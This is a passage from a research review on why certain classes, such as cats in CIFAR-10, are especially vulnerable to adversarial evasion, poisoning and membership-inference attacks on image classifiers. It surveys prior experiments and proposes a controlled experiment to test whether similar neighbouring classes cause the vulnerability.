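| Candidate cause | Expected pattern | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Similar neighbouring classes | Attacks mostly turn images into lookalike classes | Remove or replace the closest class |
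| Closeness to the decision boundary | Images at the same distance from the boundary are equally vulnerable, whatever their class | Move the boundary by changing the training weights |
| Wide variation within a class | Varied classes are vulnerable even without a lookalike | Train on a narrower selection of images, keeping the number the same |
| Predictive patterns that humans don't perceive | Altered images often get the same wrong label from separately trained models | Make the patterns useless for predicting the class during training |

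#### Similar neighbouring classes

Tian and colleagues found that confusions under attack were roughly symmetrical on all six of their datasets. In photographs of house numbers, for instance, attacks often made models classify 6 as 8 and 8 as 6. In STL-10, attacks almost never made models classify dogs as trucks. Such similarities aren't limited to one model or set of labels. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have…*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave images of trains and boats to networks trained on other classes, and the networks tended to label them as large vehicles.

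The resemblance between cats and dogs is mutual, so it can't by itself explain why cats do worse than dogs under every attack that Tian and colleagues tried. Cats would also have to resemble more classes than dogs do, or the boundary between the two classes would have to lie closer to the cats.

If classes are vulnerable because they resemble other classes, poisoning should also work best when the attacker's target label is the lookalike class. The ranking of classes by vulnerability might be the same for membership inference, because a model could memorise details of individual cats that are hard for it to distinguish from dogs.

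#### Closeness to the decision boundary

Tian and colleagues suggest that many images in the vulnerable classes lie close to a decision boundary. Their evidence is that their models spread confidence over the possible labels more evenly for images of animals than for images of vehicles, and most evenly for deer and cats.

For evasion attacks, though, an image's closeness to a decision boundary is hardly a separate explanation, because these attacks already measure it. Closeness would be more informative for an attack that doesn't alter the image, such as poisoning, but it still wouldn't explain why cats are closer to the boundary than trucks.

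#### Variation within a class

Lee and colleagues found no relation between a class's variance and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so variation within a class isn't a strong candidate for the cause of vulnerability to evasion. It remains a good candidate for membership inference, since unusual training images tend to be the most exposed. If variation were the main cause of both vulnerabilities, training on a more uniform set of cat images should make the cat class less vulnerable to both attacks, even with dogs still in the training data.

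#### Patterns that humans don't perceive

Networks also learn non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person. An attack might add the patterns of one class to an image of another. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* by altering images to fool one network and then testing a second network on them. When the second network was also fooled, it usually gave the same wrong label as the first.

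Classes that look alike could also produce that result, since two networks might both mistake a cat for a dog. A test on photos of 100 aircraft types makes this explanation less likely, because the attacker chose the target labels at random. Of the images that fooled a second network, 6% to 10% got the same wrong label that the first network gave them, compared with about 1% if the wrong labels were random.

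In their most direct test, the team altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that one network, a ResNet-18, would give it one randomly chosen label and a second network, a VGG-16, would give it another. They then relabelled all the images with the labels chosen for the ResNet-18 and trained new networks on them. To a person, nearly all these labels looked wrong, so the only useful information was in the added patterns. The new networks still labelled 51.3% and 53.9% of ordinary test photos correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

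With the second set of labels, a new VGG network reached 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%. Waseda and colleagues count the ResNet-18 result as better than guessing, although sampling error could easily explain the difference from guessing. Its poor result still fits their view that networks use these patterns differently, since the VGG network learned a lot from the same images.

They suggest that a class's robustness depends on which patterns the attack adds, but they didn't test this class by class and leave open whether other mechanisms contribute. These patterns would be a natural common cause of vulnerability to different evasion attacks, but it isn't obvious why they would make the same classes vulnerable to membership inference.

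#### The quality of what a network has learned

A more general candidate is how well a network represents images. Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019), in *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, trained networks with one class left out and then showed them images of that class. They reasoned that a network that has learned useful features should respond similarly to all of these images. One of their measures was the spread of the network's outputs around their average, so a lower score is better.

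Their measures correlated strongly with results under five evasion attacks. This correlation doesn't show that poor representation causes vulnerability, and the main scores compare networks by averaging over classes. Defences generally improved the scores, but one, which encodes pixel values differently, made the spread worse in six of eight CIFAR-10 networks. But the method also produces a score for each omitted class, so researchers could check whether these scores predict vulnerability to dissimilar attacks.

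### Tian and colleagues' interventions on cats

Tian and colleagues went beyond correlations and tried to make cats more robust. They used PGD or its temperature variant throughout.

#### Removing dogs

They attacked a defended model and found 200 cat images that it labelled "dog". They then removed all the dogs from the training set and trained a new model. Under attack, the new model labelled 119 of the 200 correctly. Removing the dogs didn't guarantee this result, because the attack could have pushed all the cats into some other class.

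It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from removing dogs. The 200 images were chosen because one model had failed on them, and a second model would probably get some right even with dogs in the training set. A nine-class problem is also easier than a ten-class one. Retraining once with all ten classes and once without trucks would have shown how many images recover anyway. If 40 recovered without trucks, for example, only 79 of the 119 that recovered without dogs would be evidence about dogs.

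#### Paying less attention to dogs

TRADES, the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier, adds a penalty when the model's output changes under attack. Tian and colleagues gave each class its own weight for this penalty. Lowering the weight for dogs from 6 to 0.5 raised robust accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 33.6%, but lowered it on dogs from 43.0% to 34.1%.

The 7.4-point gain is about twice the typical difference between two training runs, judging by the variation Pethick and colleagues found for the worst class. Tian and colleagues also report that they could raise or lower robust accuracy on cats by adjusting the weight, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the gain.

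This is good evidence that the model's robustness on cats depends on how it treats dogs, but it doesn't show that the two classes became less similar. The simplest explanation is that the boundary moved away from the cats and towards the dogs, which fits either of the first two candidates in the table.

#### White backgrounds

The cats that best resisted the attack had pure white backgrounds. The team therefore replaced the background of all 1,000 cat test images with white, without retraining the model, and robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 40.3%. With the lower weight for dogs as well, it reached 43.5%. The table groups the labels that the models gave to the attacked images.

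| Label | Original background | White background | White background and lower dog weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 262 | 403 | 435 |
| Dog | 254 | 136 | 84 |
| Other animals | 387 | 306 | 298 |
| Vehicles | 97 | 155 | 183 |

With white backgrounds, the model labelled fewer cats as dogs or other animals but more as vehicles, mostly airplanes. This suggests that the model relies partly on the background when it confuses one class with another. The two changes together added 173 correct labels, fewer than the 215 expected from summing their separate gains. This would make sense if both changes work partly by stopping the model from labelling the same cats as dogs.

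Some of the improvement could simply come from the limit on pixel values. White pixels already have the highest possible value, and attacks normally keep pixels within the valid range, so an attacker can darken a white background but can't brighten it. This leaves fewer ways to alter the image. A plain grey background would remove this advantage. Testing white backgrounds on the other nine classes would show whether the effect is specific to cats.

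#### Coloured digits

A smaller experiment with handwritten digits is in some ways more convincing. Tian and colleagues gave the digits coloured backgrounds in both training and test images. Some pairs, such as 2 and 3, shared a background, and others, such as 2 and 5, did not. After adversarial training, the pairs that the model confused under attack matched the pairs that shared a background. With standard training, the backgrounds had almost no effect on accuracy.

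Here the researchers created the similarity themselves, so it can't be a result of the model's confusion. But the colours were artificial and the perturbation budget was very large, so it isn't clear how much backgrounds matter for ordinary photos.

None of these experiments compared different kinds of attack. They show that neighbours and backgrounds affect robustness to PGD, but not whether these factors also affect vulnerability to poisoning or membership inference. Later, Lee and colleagues changed which classes were present, and Jin and colleagues penalised concentrated confusions, but both groups measured only evasion.

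### Do different attacks disrupt the same parts of a network?

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, made their changes inside the network. The first layer of their CIFAR-10 network, an undefended ResNet-20, turns each image into 16 filtered versions called channels. They replaced a few of an original image's channels with those from its attacked version. The rest of the network then processed the mixture, so any change in the output had to come from the replaced channels.

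They compared three evasion attacks. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that needs less manual tuning. The version of the Carlini-Wagner attack they used looks for a small change, measured by its overall length. HopSkipJump uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

Under Auto-PGD, replacing a single channel lowered accuracy by up to 19 points. Replacing some sets of three channels lowered it by more than 90 points, though most sets had little effect. Coppola and Lee ranked the sets by how much replacing them changed the network's output scores, and the ranking was mostly the same under all three attacks.

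This is stronger evidence than a correlation between final success rates, because it shows where in the network the attacks have similar effects. However, the 560 sets of three channels overlap, so they don't provide 560 independent pieces of evidence. Each of the sixteen channels appears in 105 sets, and one very sensitive channel would move all 105 up the ranking under every attack.

Coppola and Lee offer a plausible reason why some channels matter more. Each channel has a kernel, a small grid of learned weights, and channels with larger weights tended to be more vulnerable. Large weights amplify any change to the image, so random noise might produce much the same ranking. Repeating the experiment with random noise of the same size would test this. If the ranking stayed the same, the agreement would reflect how the network amplifies changes in general rather than something specific to adversarial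 attacks.

The attacks' effects differed greatly in size. The Carlini-Wagner attack and HopSkipJump caused comparable drops in accuracy only when Coppola and Lee replaced nearly all the channels. They take this as a sign that the attacks affect the network differently. A simpler possibility is that these two attacks changed the images less, because both try to find the smallest change that works, while Auto-PGD can use its whole budget.

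The study compares channels rather than classes, and the only attacks it compares are evasion attacks on the CIFAR-10 network. To connect its findings to class vulnerability, researchers could repeat the channel replacements separately for each class. If cats and trucks failed through different channels, and all three attacks relied on the same channels for cats, researchers could then retrain the network with smaller weights in those cat channels. If the attacks exploit a shared weakness, this retraining should make cats less vulnerable to all three.

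### An experiment with unlike attacks

A direct test would change one candidate cause, retrain the model, run several unlike attacks and compare the results with predictions made beforehand. For similar neighbours, it could go as follows:

1. Train one set of CIFAR-10 models without dogs and another without trucks, using ten seeds for each. Both sets then have nine classes and the same number of training images.
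2. Use a separate network to measure how close cats and automobiles are to their nearest remaining class. This shows whether removing a class actually changed the similarity.
3. Attack cats and automobiles in both settings with a strong evasion attack, targeted poisoning and membership inference. Use the same images in both settings, and only target labels that both settings have.
4. Score each attack in a way that excludes clean errors, such as the success rate on images that the model labels correctly without an attack.

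Training the models normally and giving the evasion attack a small budget would allow all three attacks to use the same training method. The effect of a lookalike on attack A is then

effect_A = [v_A(cat, no dogs) − v_A(cat, no trucks)] − [v_A(automobile, no dogs) − v_A(automobile, no trucks)]

Suppose evasion succeeds on 70% of cats when trucks are removed and 50% when dogs are removed. For automobiles, it succeeds on 30% when dogs are removed and 20% when trucks are removed. The effect is (50 − 70) − (30 − 20) = −30 points. A negative effect means that removing a class's own lookalike protects it more than removing an unrelated class does. Any protection from having one fewer class cancels out if it is the same for cats and automobiles.

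Ten seeds per setting should be enough for evasion. If scores vary between runs by 2.5 points, as the worst class did in Pethick and colleagues' study, the effect has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Poisoning takes more computation because every attack involves training a new model. Fifty images per class, three target labels and eight runs per attack would require 4,800 runs across the two settings, which is a lot but far fewer than the 72,000 the gradient-matching study needed.

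#### Possible results

Researchers should decide in advance how small an effect would count as no effect. They should also record what each explanation predicts for every attack, because almost any mix of results can seem reasonable afterwards. The table gives the main possibilities.

| Evasion | Poisoning | Membership inference | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Negative | Similar neighbours are a common cause of vulnerability to all three attacks |
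| Negative | Negative | None | They are a common cause for evasion and poisoning, but agreement with membership inference needs another explanation |
| Negative | None | None | They affect evasion only, so they can't explain why unlike attacks agree |
| Negative | Positive | Any | They affect evasion and poisoning in opposite ways, so any agreement between the two exists despite them |
| None | None | None | They aren't an important cause for these classes, provided that step 2 confirms a real change in similarity |

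The size of the effect also matters. If removing lookalikes lowers vulnerability to all three attacks but closes only a fifth of the gap between cats and automobiles, most of the gap must have other causes. If several interventions each have a small effect, each on a different mix of attacks, Thomson's explanation that there are many small weaknesses would be more convincing than a single general weakness.

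Even if the effect were negative for every attack, class difficulty might be what links the attacks, because removing dogs also makes cats easier to classify without an attack. To test this, a third set of models could keep all ten classes but train on fewer cats, with the number chosen to raise the clean error for cats by about as much as removing dogs lowers it. If the effect on all three attacks were then about as large but positive, difficulty would be enough to explain the result. If only removing dogs had a clear effect on the attacks, the presence of a lookalike class would be the better explanation.

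#### A cheaper version with coloured digits

The coloured-digit experiment could serve as a pilot. For each model, the researchers would randomly assign four digits to one background colour, three to a second, two to a third and one to a fourth. Digits in the group of four would have the most lookalikes, and the digit with its own colour would have the fewest. Because each model would get a new random assignment, the shapes of the digits couldn't explain a consistent difference between the groups.

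If similar neighbours are a common cause, vulnerability to both evasion and poisoning should rise with the size of a digit's colour group. If only vulnerability to evasion does, it would be hard to argue that similarity explains agreement between the two attacks on real photos. Membership inference would probably reveal little here because models make very few errors on handwritten digits, so that comparison would need the larger experiment.
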